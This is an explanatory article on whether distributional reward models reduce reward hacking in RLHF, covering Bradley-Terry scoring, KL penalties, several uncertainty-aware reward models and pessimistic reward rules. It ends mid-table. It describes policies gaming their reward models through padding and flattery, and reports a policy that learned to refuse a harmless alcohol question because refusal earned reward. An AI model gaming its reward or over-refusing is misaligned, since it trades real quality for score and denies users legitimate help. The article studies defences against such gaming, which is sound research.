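# Do distributional reward models reduce reward hacking when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning?

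## What is reward hacking, and what would a distribution change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The reward model usually gives each answer one number. Reward hacking happens when training raises that number by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, without making the answers better. A distributional reward model instead gives each answer a range of possible rewards, each with a probability. The hope is that training can then give less weight to high scores that rest on little evidence.

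### From comparisons to a policy update

Lambert (2025) describes the procedure in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers begin with a language model that already follows instructions. They then collect comparisons of responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts, and developers score the responses with the reward model and adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this procedure, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

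Developers rely on comparisons because people usually find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred GPT-4's reply, which said that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and suggested checking a recent source. A reward model learns from many thousands of records like this, each with a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice.

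Turning winners into scores takes a rule, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 otherwise. The reward model is usually a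 language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the whole response into a single number.

The policy update then maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that has drifted by 10 units of KL loses one point of reward. The higher $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less room it has to increase its reward, including by producing outputs that the reward model overrates.

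Several procedures for this step recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes a response more likely when its reward exceeds a learned estimate, and clips each update to limit how much the policy can change at once. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) proposed for RLHF as a simpler alternative to PPO, drops the learned estimate and compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes it, also needs no learned estimate and normalises each reward against those of its group. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. It draws n responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

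### How a policy comes to exploit its reward model

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for how good a response really is. Nobody can compute that true quality, so researchers use a separate measure, the gold evaluator, to check whether training has helped. The gold evaluator may be a panel of people, an AI judge, or another reward model that they have reason to trust more. In reward hacking, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold evaluation stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues charted this divergence in 2023, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues call it the canonical signature of reward hacking in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026).

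Many of the experiments express the gold evaluation as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison model's response. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared its responses with those of GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, picked the winner, with the order of the two responses randomised. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of the time. The reliability of a win rate depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini's instructions listed conciseness among the criteria but also included a rule against marking down long responses, so it is hard to know how severely it would have treated padding.

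Padding and flattering the user are two of the best-known hacks. Annotators often prefer fuller answers, so the reward model learns to favor length and the policy learns to be long-winded. Sun and colleagues report a stranger case, in which they trained a policy with PPO against an ordinary scalar reward model and then asked it, "How much alcohol can I drink per day?" The response called the question a violation of personal responsibility, public health and legal duties, and warned of organ damage and criminal charges. They attribute this to the policy having learned that refusing reliably earned reward whenever a question contained a risky-sounding word. The two printed examples (the other concerns free clothes) can't show how common this behavior was, but they illustrate how a policy can extend caution that is right for some prompts to prompts where it helps nobody.

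This can happen even with a good reward model. Suppose that ten responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the reward model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Best-of-ten sampling returns the response with the highest score, which will overstate that response's quality by about 1.5 points on average. Reinforcement learning does something similar, but more gradually and over far more samples. It also causes what Liu and colleagues describe as a shift of distribution. As the policy changes, it produces responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and good accuracy on the original comparisons doesn't guarantee good accuracy on these new responses.

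### Two responses with the same average

If a scalar reward model gives two responses a score of 2, the policy update uses the same reward for both, even if one score rests on thousands of similar comparisons and the other on few or none. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists this among the basic defects of the standard design, whose scores are deterministic and overconfident and omit the uncertainty in people's preferences.

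Now suppose a distributional reward model scores the same pair. Response A is a plain, familiar answer, and the model gives its reward a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. Response B is unusual, and the model gives its reward a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. A's reward almost certainly lies between 1.4 and 2.6, while B's could easily be 0.5 or 3.5.

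The policy update still needs one number for each response, the effective reward. A pessimistic rule obtains it by subtracting something for the spread. For normal distributions Hahami and colleagues derive the rule "mean minus variance divided by $2\beta$". If $\beta$ is 0.5, the deduction is simply the variance:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 0.2 | 1.96 |
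| Response B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A small difference in reward can have a large effect on the policy, because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, a policy trained on the means would too, but one trained on the effective rewards would write A nearly seven times as often as B.

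B's distribution is symmetric, so B is as likely to be worth 3 or more as 1 or less, and the deduction will sometimes steer the policy away from an unusual, excellent response. The case for pessimism despite this loss is that training searches for high scores. Where the reward model's errors are large, that search will find responses the model overrates more readily than ones it underrates.

### Disagreement and ignorance

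A wide distribution can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the labels, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Sun and colleagues tie the aleatoric kind to inconsistent preference labels and the epistemic kind to responses unlike those in the training data. The practical difference is that more data of the same kind would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

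Suppose a thousand people compare two jokes and 730 prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1 describes their preferences correctly, and asking another thousand people would change it little. The other 270 have different tastes, which the score difference already accounts for. A policy that shifts towards the first joke gains a point of reward, and that gain reflects a real preference. By contrast, the reward model has to extrapolate to score a poem in a form that no annotator ever saw, and the score may be two points too high. A policy that stumbles on this kind of poem then gains two points of undeserved reward. It can exploit the error until someone collects comparisons of such poems, which would expose it.

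This is why the source of the spread matters so much for reward hacking. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, the variance term helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses a penalty that favours responses with high estimated reward and low epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both where separately trained models disagree and where human annotators do. There can be other reasons to discount for annotator disagreement, such as keeping a policy away from contested answers, but doing so is a choice about what the policy should value and does not close a loophole. For example, it would steer the policy from the joke that most people liked towards one that everybody found passable.

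The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in real data than in the example. With three annotators instead of a thousand, a two-to-one split is very weak evidence of what the wider public prefers, so noisy labels on a rare type of prompt also produce ignorance. A single standard deviation may combine the two in any proportion.

### More accurate, steadier, or harder to exploit

Papers in this area often claim several benefits at once. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues claim more accurate rewards, learning that continues for more steps, and a higher peak win rate, and they group all three under reward hacking. Each benefit needs different evidence, and a method can provide one without the others.

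Accuracy is the easiest to measure. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known winners, the distributional model of Sun and colleagues chose correctly 84.2% of the time, a modest gain over the 82.9% of a scalar Bradley-Terry model. The average of five scalar models scored slightly higher, at 84.8%. The test used only the mean of each distribution, so it could not show whether the spread was useful. It also used a fixed set of responses, whereas hacking occurs on responses that a policy finds by searching for reward. A less accurate reward model could even be harder to exploit if its spread were wide wherever its errors were large.

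Steadier training means that the policy improves for longer before its quality drops, or that its quality fluctuates less along the way. Developers can get much of this by raising $\beta$, since a policy that hardly changes has little opportunity to deteriorate. A deduction for uncertainty may work partly in the same way, by reducing the reward for changing the policy. In that case, the same deterioration would still happen, but later.

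A distributional reward model reduces reward hacking if it is harder to exploit, meaning that after a comparable amount of optimisation, a larger share of the gain in proxy reward reflects real improvement, as measured by the gold evaluator on the same responses. Higher accuracy or a later peak in gold score makes this more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Rewards and returns

The word "distributional" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with its use in reward models. PPO learns a value function, or critic, that predicts the return, the total reward still to come from a given point. In distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed in 2017, the critic predicts the whole distribution of the return. For a half-written response, this distribution has some width because the policy may finish the response well or badly.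 Once the response is complete, nothing remains to be sampled. If the reward model is scalar, the return is then just the score, so the distribution has no width even when the score is badly wrong.

A distributional reward model represents uncertainty in the score itself, which Hahami and colleagues consider the relevant random variable for RLHF. Distributional reward models and distributional critics can be used separately. A distributional critic trained on a scalar reward model would learn in detail how a flawed score varies, but the policy could still exploit the flaw. RLOO, GRPO and best-of-n sampling have no critic, but each can use a reward distribution once a rule reduces it to a single number per response.

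## How does a reward model learn a distribution instead of a score?

When an annotator compares two responses, the data record which one the annotator preferred, but not how sure the annotator was or how good either response was on its own. The preference is enough to train a scalar reward model, which only has to score the preferred response higher. A distributional reward model also has to output a spread, and the training data contain no target values for the spread. Some designs infer it from ordinary comparisons, some learn it from ratings of single responses, and others calculate how tightly the training data constrain the score. These methods measure different things, so the choice of method affects which responses have a wide spread and are therefore penalized for uncertainty.

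### A mean and a standard deviation from comparisons

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) of Sun and colleagues stays close to the standard design. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a final layer with two outputs for each response instead of one. The first output is $\mu$, the mean of a normal distribution over the reward. The second is $\log \sigma$, the logarithm of its standard deviation, which can take any value while $\sigma$ stays positive. They trained it on ordinary comparisons, each with a winner and a loser.

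The Bradley-Terry formula needs two definite scores, and PURM supplies two distributions. Sun and colleagues therefore average the formula over all the rewards that the two responses might have. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so a double average over both rewards reduces to a single average over their difference, $z$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(z \,\middle|\, \mu_1-\mu_2,\ \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\right) dz$$

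This integral is hard to solve exactly, so training approximates it by sampling. For each comparison, the reward model outputs two means and two standard deviations. The training program draws random values of $z$ by multiplying standard normal noise by the combined standard deviation and adding the difference in means. It applies the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to each value and averages the results. The loss is the negative logarithm of that average, as in the scalar case. Because each $z$ is calculated from the difference in means and the combined standard deviation by simple arithmetic, the program can calculate how a small change in either would alter the loss and adjust the network accordingly.

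The labels affect $\sigma$ because the logistic function is curved. Above zero it flattens out towards 1, so if the difference in means is positive, moving $z$ down by two points loses more probability than moving it up by two points gains. With a difference of 1 and no spread, the predicted preference is 0.73. With the same difference and a combined standard deviation of 2, it drops to about 0.65. Below zero the curve bends the other way, and the same spread raises a prediction of 0.27 to 0.35. The loss changes as follows:

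| | No spread | Combined standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner has the higher mean, by 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Winner has the lower mean, by 1 | 1.31 | 1.04 |

A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the loss when the reward model ranks two responses correctly, and a larger $\sigma$ reduces it when the ranking is wrong. Over many comparisons of similar responses, $\sigma$ therefore tends to end up larger where the model often ranks them incorrectly. Sun and colleagues see this as a form of learned confidence. But correcting the means also reduces the loss on a wrong prediction, and training adjusts the means and standard deviations at the same time. It is therefore unclear how much of an error will lead to a larger $\sigma$ and how much to a smaller difference in means.

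### What comparisons can identify

In the example above, a difference of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicts that 65% of people will prefer the first response. A scalar model whose scores differ by about 0.61 predicts the same. If 650 of 1,000 people chose the first response, both models would fit perfectly, and more judgements of this pair would not distinguish them. Repeated labels on one pair determine only one probability, and PURM can match it with different combinations of difference and spread. The labels also don't determine how the spread is divided between the responses. A combined standard deviation of 2 could mean 1.4 for each, or 2 for one and 0 for the other.

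Pairs on which people split evenly are even less useful for learning the spread. If the two means are already equal, the formula gives 0.5 for every value of $\sigma$, so these comparisons don't constrain the spread, even though they have the most disagreement.

Overlapping comparisons can help a reward model learn the spread of each response's reward. Suppose responses A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and only B's reward varies, with a standard deviation of 2. People would then choose A over B, and B over C, 65% of the time. Scalar scores that fit those two figures put A 1.22 above C, which predicts that A beats C 77% of the time. The actual figure would be 88%, because B's spread doesn't affect that comparison. No three scalar scores fit all three percentages, and the mismatch points to B as the noisy one.

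Determining every spread takes at least five responses. Four responses give six pairs but seven unknowns: four means and four standard deviations, less one because adding a constant to every mean doesn't affect the comparisons. Five responses give ten pairs and nine unknowns. Even then, each pair needs enough labels to estimate its percentage accurately. The inference also assumes that people's choices follow the logistic function. If they follow a slightly different curve, scalar scores may fail to fit even when no response has any spread.

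In preference datasets, by contrast, developers typically have only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, so each response appears once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They compare this with a public chatbot arena in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Even estimating only a score for each of $N$ responses, without a spread, takes a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to $N \log N$.

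Reward models work despite this because they calculate scores from features that many responses share. Training on a comparison of two recipes therefore also changes the scores of other recipes. PURM has to learn its standard deviations in the same indirect way, so the $\sigma$ of a response mostly reflects how well the model did on responses with similar features. Which responses count as similar depends on the data, the network, and how long it trains.

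PURM's formula averages over the rewards separately for each comparison, as though both responses got new rewards every time someone judged them. This is a fair description of annotators with different tastes, but a poor one of a response with a fixed reward that the model has wrong, because the same error would affect every comparison involving that response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, accordingly classes models that predict a mean and a variance as capturing aleatoric uncertainty. Sun and colleagues claim that PURM can also detect unfamiliar data. The loss does not guarantee this, so the claim depends on their experiments.

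### Ratings from one to nine

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a reward model on comparisons, but without the logistic function. For each response, its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) assigns a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9.

A language model can produce a distribution over scores without an extra layer, because it already assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that could come next. Chen and colleagues insert the prompt and response into a template that sets out rating criteria, read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9, and divide each by their total so that they sum to one. They stop at 9 because most language models represent 10 as two tokens, which would take more than one pass to score.

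The chance that one response outscores the other is then a sum. For each rating that the chosen response $c$ might get, multiply its probability by the chance that the rejected response $r$ gets something lower, and add up the results:

$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_r(t)$$

Suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for ratings 6, 7 and 8, and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for ratings 5, 6 and 7. A 6 for the chosen response wins only against a 5, which contributes $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. A 7 wins against a 5 or a 6 and contributes $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. An 8 always wins and contributes 0.3. The chosen response therefore wins with probability 0.71, the rejected one wins with probability 0.06, and they tie with probability 0.23. The loss is the negative logarithm of 0.71, so it penalizes a tie as much as a win for the rejected response.

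Leaving out the logistic function changes what a model can learn about spread from the data. Chen and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of their general approach, in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution of fixed width. An ordinary scalar reward model therefore already allows for the same amount of noise in every pair. PURM adds its own spread to that fixed noise, which makes the two hard to tell apart. OPRM has no fixed noise, so its nine probabilities have to account for all the disagreement. If people split evenly over two responses, the model has to spread its probabilities over several ratings for at least one of them, because giving each a single certain rating would make at least one of the recorded choices have probability zero and the loss infinite.

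An even split in preferences between two responses doesn't determine which one the model should treat as controversial. If both responses have equal probabilities for all nine ratings, each outscores the other 44% of the time. The fit is even better, at 50% each, if one response is certain to get a 5 and the other is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9. Swapping those two distributions would fit the split equally well.

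Comparisons also leave the ratings without a fixed meaning. Chen and colleagues show that moving some of the winner's probability to a higher rating never reduces the winner's calculated chance of winning, and neither does moving some of the loser's probability to a lower one. Training therefore pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1, even when both answers were mediocre. To counter this, they added a label of good, normal or bad to each response and trained the model to put its probability in the matching range, which was 7 to 9 for good, 4 to 6 for normal and 1 to 3 for bad. In a first version, the loss no longer distinguished between ratings inside a range when the two responses had different labels. They therefore enlarged the set of rating pairs that count as correct, so that separating the two responses would still reduce the loss.

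With these labels, the 32-billion-parameter model became better calibrated. When Chen and colleagues sorted its ratings into the three levels, its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench but rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a test with objectively correct answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that their general-purpose labels, which an AI model wrote and people lightly corrected, introduced noise.

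### Quantiles from absolute ratings

A dataset that rates each response separately can show the spread of ratings more directly. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses such data to train a Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which predicts many quantiles of the ratings. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of the ratings do not exceed. Together, the quantiles describe the shape of the distribution, so QRM does not have to assume that it is normal or has a single peak.

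The method needs a loss that is lowest at the right cut-off. If the rating is $y$, the prediction is $q$ and the target is the $\tau$ quantile, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is near the top of the ratings. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish ten responses, and raters gave eight of them a 1 and two a 0. A model that minimises squared error predicts 0.8, a rating that nobody gave. For the 0.1 quantile, the total loss for a prediction $q$ between 0 and 1 is $0.8 + q$, so the best prediction is 0. For the median, it is $4 - 3q$, so the best prediction is 1. Together, these two quantiles show that most of the responses did well and a few did badly.

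Dorka estimates 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, for each of 19 attributes. The attributes come from eight datasets and include helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. He scales every rating to lie between 0 and 1 and uses up to 60,000 examples per attribute. The features come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already works as a Bradley-Terry reward model. He keeps this model's weights fixed, so he can compute the features once and reuse them. Each of the 361 quantile predictors is a linear function of those features. He fits each quantile separately, and the loss doesn't prevent the predicted 0.30 quantile from falling below the predicted 0.25 quantile.

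QRM then combines the attributes using a small gating network, which takes the features of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to one. Readability can therefore count for more when the prompt asks for code. The final 0.05 quantile is the weighted sum of the attributes' 0.05 quantiles, and the other quantiles are computed the same way. Dorka trains the gating network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the final distribution as the score. The quantile predictors stay fixed during this step, so the comparisons affect only the weights, and the spread of each attribute still comes from the ratings.

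Averaging the attributes' quantiles doesn't produce a mixture of their distributions, though Dorka calls it one. If a response is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with equal weights, a mixture would put half its probability on 1 and half on 0. Dorka's formula makes every quantile 0.5, so the final distribution has no spread and no longer shows the conflict between the attributes, although a careful policy might avoid such a response. The formula does give the distribution of a weighted total if all attributes rise and fall together, which is a strong assumption. Both methods give the same mean, so the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy tests that use the mean. It does affect the risk-averse training that Dorka also tried, which gives extra weight to low rewards.

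If each response has a single rating, QRM's quantiles capture how ratings vary among responses whose features give similar results in a linear formula. That variation may come partly from raters with different values and partly from differences in quality that the formula doesn't account for, so it isn't quite the disagreement among people that Dorka's introduction describes. Dorka says the method models aleatoric uncertainty, and he leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response to future work.

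### Repeated labels on the same response

Several judgements of the same response would measure disagreement directly. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains its reward model on such data. Each judge puts a response into one of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with a verdict of harmless or harmful. The reward model learns to predict the share of judges who choose each category. Each category has a fixed reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful, and PPO receives the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted shares.

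Their loss is the optimal transport distance, the least effort needed to turn the predicted shares into the true ones. The effort of moving probability between two categories is the amount moved times the difference in their rewards. Suppose 90% of judges found a response helpful and harmless, and 10% found it somewhat helpful and harmless. Misplacing that 10% in "unhelpful and harmless" gives a loss of 0.15, while misplacing it in "unhelpful and harmful" gives 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, would penalize both mistakes equally. But the transport loss doesn't penalize confusing a useless answer with a dangerous one if the dangerous one is helpful, because "unhelpful and harmless" and "helpful and harmful" both have a reward of −1.

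Li and colleagues collected labels for 24,000 responses by prompting a commercial language model to play different people, such as a 50-year-old female chief executive. The reward model therefore learned the spread of opinion among simulated judges, which may be narrower than the spread among actual users or simply different.

An easier option is to record how strong each preference was. Hahami and colleagues observe that an ordinary label is the same whether the preference was 51% or 99%, and that this harms calibration. They suggest keeping the annotator's confidence, which is easy to obtain if the annotator is an AI model that can output a number. Confidence labels give a better estimate of the preference probability for each pair, but that probability alone can't distinguish a small difference in reward from a larger one with more spread.

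### Uncertainty from the amount of data

Another approach is to use a Bayesian last layer. Most scalar reward models compute the score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of features the language model extracts from a response and $w$ is the list of weights in the final layer. Training normally gives one best value of $w$. The Bayesian version also uses other values of $w$ that fit the comparisons almost as well, and calculates the spread of the score from them.

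*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the calculation for the Bradley-Terry loss. It starts from a normal prior on the weights with precision $\lambda$, meaning that each weight has a variance of $1/\lambda$ before any data arrive. After training, a Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the best $w$, and makes it narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. The steepness comes from the comparisons. If $u_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the model's predicted preference, then

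$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i u_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{variance of the reward} = h^{\top} H^{-1} h$$

Suppose a hundred comparisons each compare a response that cites a source with one that doesn't, with a predicted preference of 0.73, and none of them involves a poem. With $\lambda$ at 1, the standard deviation of the weight for citing a source falls from 1 to about 0.22, while that of the weight for being a poem stays at 1. A poem will therefore get a wide reward distribution. If the annotators had been more divided and the predicted preference were 0.6, the standard deviation for citing a source would be slightly smaller, at 0.20. The spread here depends mainly on how many comparisons varied the feature, and hardly on how much annotators disagreed, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

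The method also takes little compute. According to Hahami and colleagues, it produces a normal distribution from one pass through the reward model plus a matrix multiplication. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the final layer (about 512 parameters) of an already trained reward model, without retraining, and uses the result to choose which comparisons to ask people for next.

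Its main limitation is that it takes the features as given, so the calculated spread covers only uncertainty about the last layer. If the language model represents a confident falsehood in nearly the same way as a confident truth, the falsehood will get a similarly high score and narrow spread. How serious this is depends on how much the features capture. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that they capture a lot, citing experiments in which researchers froze a network that had learned misleading shortcuts and retrained only its last layer on a small, clean dataset. The network became much more robust, so the features must already have held the relevant information. But a developer who doesn't know which shortcut a policy will exploit has no such dataset.

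### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Distributional reward models rank responses about as well as scalar ones, and often slightly better. These are the closest comparisons on RewardBench:

| Source | Distributional model | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Dorka | QRM, 91.2% | ArmoRM, 90.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | PURM, 84.2% | Bradley-Terry, 82.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | OPRM with 32 billion parameters, 91.3% | Bradley-Terry, same size, 89.9% |

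The rows use different training data and language models, so only the comparison within each row is informative. ArmoRM is a good comparison for QRM because it also predicts 19 attributes and combines them with a gating network, but it predicts a single number for each attribute. QRM scored higher on difficult chat questions, 78.5% to 76.8%, and lower on safety, 91.1% to 92.2%. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but an overall lead of 0.4 points with no error bars is weak evidence for that. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied QRM's features scored 83.6%. Most of QRM's improvement over that model evidently came from something it shares with ArmoRM, such as the extra ratings data, and very little from predicting distributions.

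PURM beat its scalar counterpart in all four categories of the benchmark, with its largest lead in reasoning (96.3% to 94.0%). On difficult chat questions it scored 50.2%, barely better than guessing, and the scalar model scored 48.8%. If the policy's training prompts include many questions like these, the ranking will often be wrong, however wide or narrow the predicted distribution is.

Chen and colleagues tested OPRM on three further benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 63.9% on PPE Preference, which uses people's choices, 66.1% on PPE Correctness, which uses questions with verifiable answers, and 75.6% on RMB, which mixes pairs with choices among five responses. They report gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Their ablation is a fairer test because it trained the same language model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and OPRM's advantage there was 1.1 to 2.1 points.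 One of their baselines, a scalar Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek, had the highest PPE Preference score, 68.3%, but scored only 57.9% on RMB. Larger size didn't consistently help OPRM, as the 72-billion-parameter version did worse overall than the 32-billion one. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, however, model size and the choice of starting weights had the largest effect on performance.

None of these accuracy figures measures resistance to optimisation, because they ignore the spread and come from fixed sets of responses. *RewardUQ* includes measures that use the spread, such as the share of comparisons in which the reward model is confidently wrong, meaning that it ranks the responses in the wrong order and their plausible ranges of reward don't overlap. But this measure also relies on a fixed set of responses. A reward model could add ten points to any answer that ends with a certain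 odd phrase and still get a perfect score, as long as the phrase never appears in the benchmark. If a policy came across the phrase during training, it would soon learn to add it to its answers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, which matters when training uses a KL penalty. Doubling every score leaves the ranking and the benchmark result unchanged, but it gives the policy as much extra room to exploit errors as halving $\beta$ would. Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is true for best-of-n sampling but not for training with a KL penalty. In Sun and colleagues' training runs, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

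## How does the distribution reach the policy update?

A distributional reward model can affect training only through the number that the policy update receives. If that number is the mean of the distribution, the spread has no effect, and a scalar model with the same means would train the same policy. Any gain from such a design must therefore come from better estimates of the mean. In Li and colleagues' crowd-feedback model, for example, PPO receives only the average of the model's six category rewards.

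Learning a spread also changes the means, and may improve them. PURM can fit some wrong rankings with a larger $\sigma$, so mislabelled comparisons may distort its means less. But it can also widen the gaps between means. In the earlier example, a difference of 1 between two means with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicted the same preference as a scalar difference of 0.61. The preferred response therefore earns a policy about 1.6 times as much extra reward as it would under the scalar model, as if the developer had lowered $\beta$. The policy that Sun and colleagues trained on PURM with no uncertainty penalty did slightly better than one trained on a scalar model, and either effect could be the reason.

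Drawing a random reward from the distribution doesn't use the spread either. If a response's reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the draw will sometimes be 3.5 and sometimes 0.5. The RLOO update is proportional to the rewards, so sampling makes each update noisier, but the average over many draws is the same as if the reward were always 2.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports that predicting a distribution reduced jailbreaks only when a risk-averse rule, rather than the mean, turned the distribution into a number. Its preference models learned from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the jailbreak rate measured how often a model preferred the harmful answer to a manipulative prompt. The rate was 25.1% for a standard model. For a model that predicted a categorical distribution, it was 32.1% with the mean and 13.4% with the risk-averse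 rule, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For a model that predicted a mean and a variance, the risk-averse rule cut the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% but lowered accuracy by two points. These figures describe the preference models' choices, not the behavior of a policy trained on them.

### A worst case at a price

Hahami and colleagues derive their pessimistic rule from robust optimisation, which plans for the worst plausible case. They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward model's distribution $p$ with a less favorable one, $Q$. With no limit, the adversary would put all the probability on the lowest possible reward. They therefore charge the adversary $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$, and define the effective reward as the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

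$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The adversary thus shifts probability towards low rewards. The logarithm of $Q^*/p$ is $-r/\beta - \log C$, and its average under $Q^*$ is the KL divergence. Multiplying that average by $\beta$ and adding the average reward cancels both terms in $r$, which leaves

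$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ensemble of ten reward models, in which eight give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one. Suppose the eight score it 6 and the two score it −2, so the mean is 4.4. At $\beta = 10$, the adversary raises the weight on −2 from 20% to about 36%, which lowers the average to 3.14. Adding the KL penalty of 0.67 gives an effective reward of 3.81.

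As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the distribution increases and the effective reward approaches the mean, 4.4. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the penalty disappears and the effective reward approaches the minimum, −2. Researchers had already used both limits, the mean and the minimum of an ensemble, as rewards, and a later section compares the results.

For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ has an exact solution, and the formula reduces to the mean-minus-variance rule from earlier:

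$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose response A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Their order depends on $\beta$:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.88 | 4.99 |
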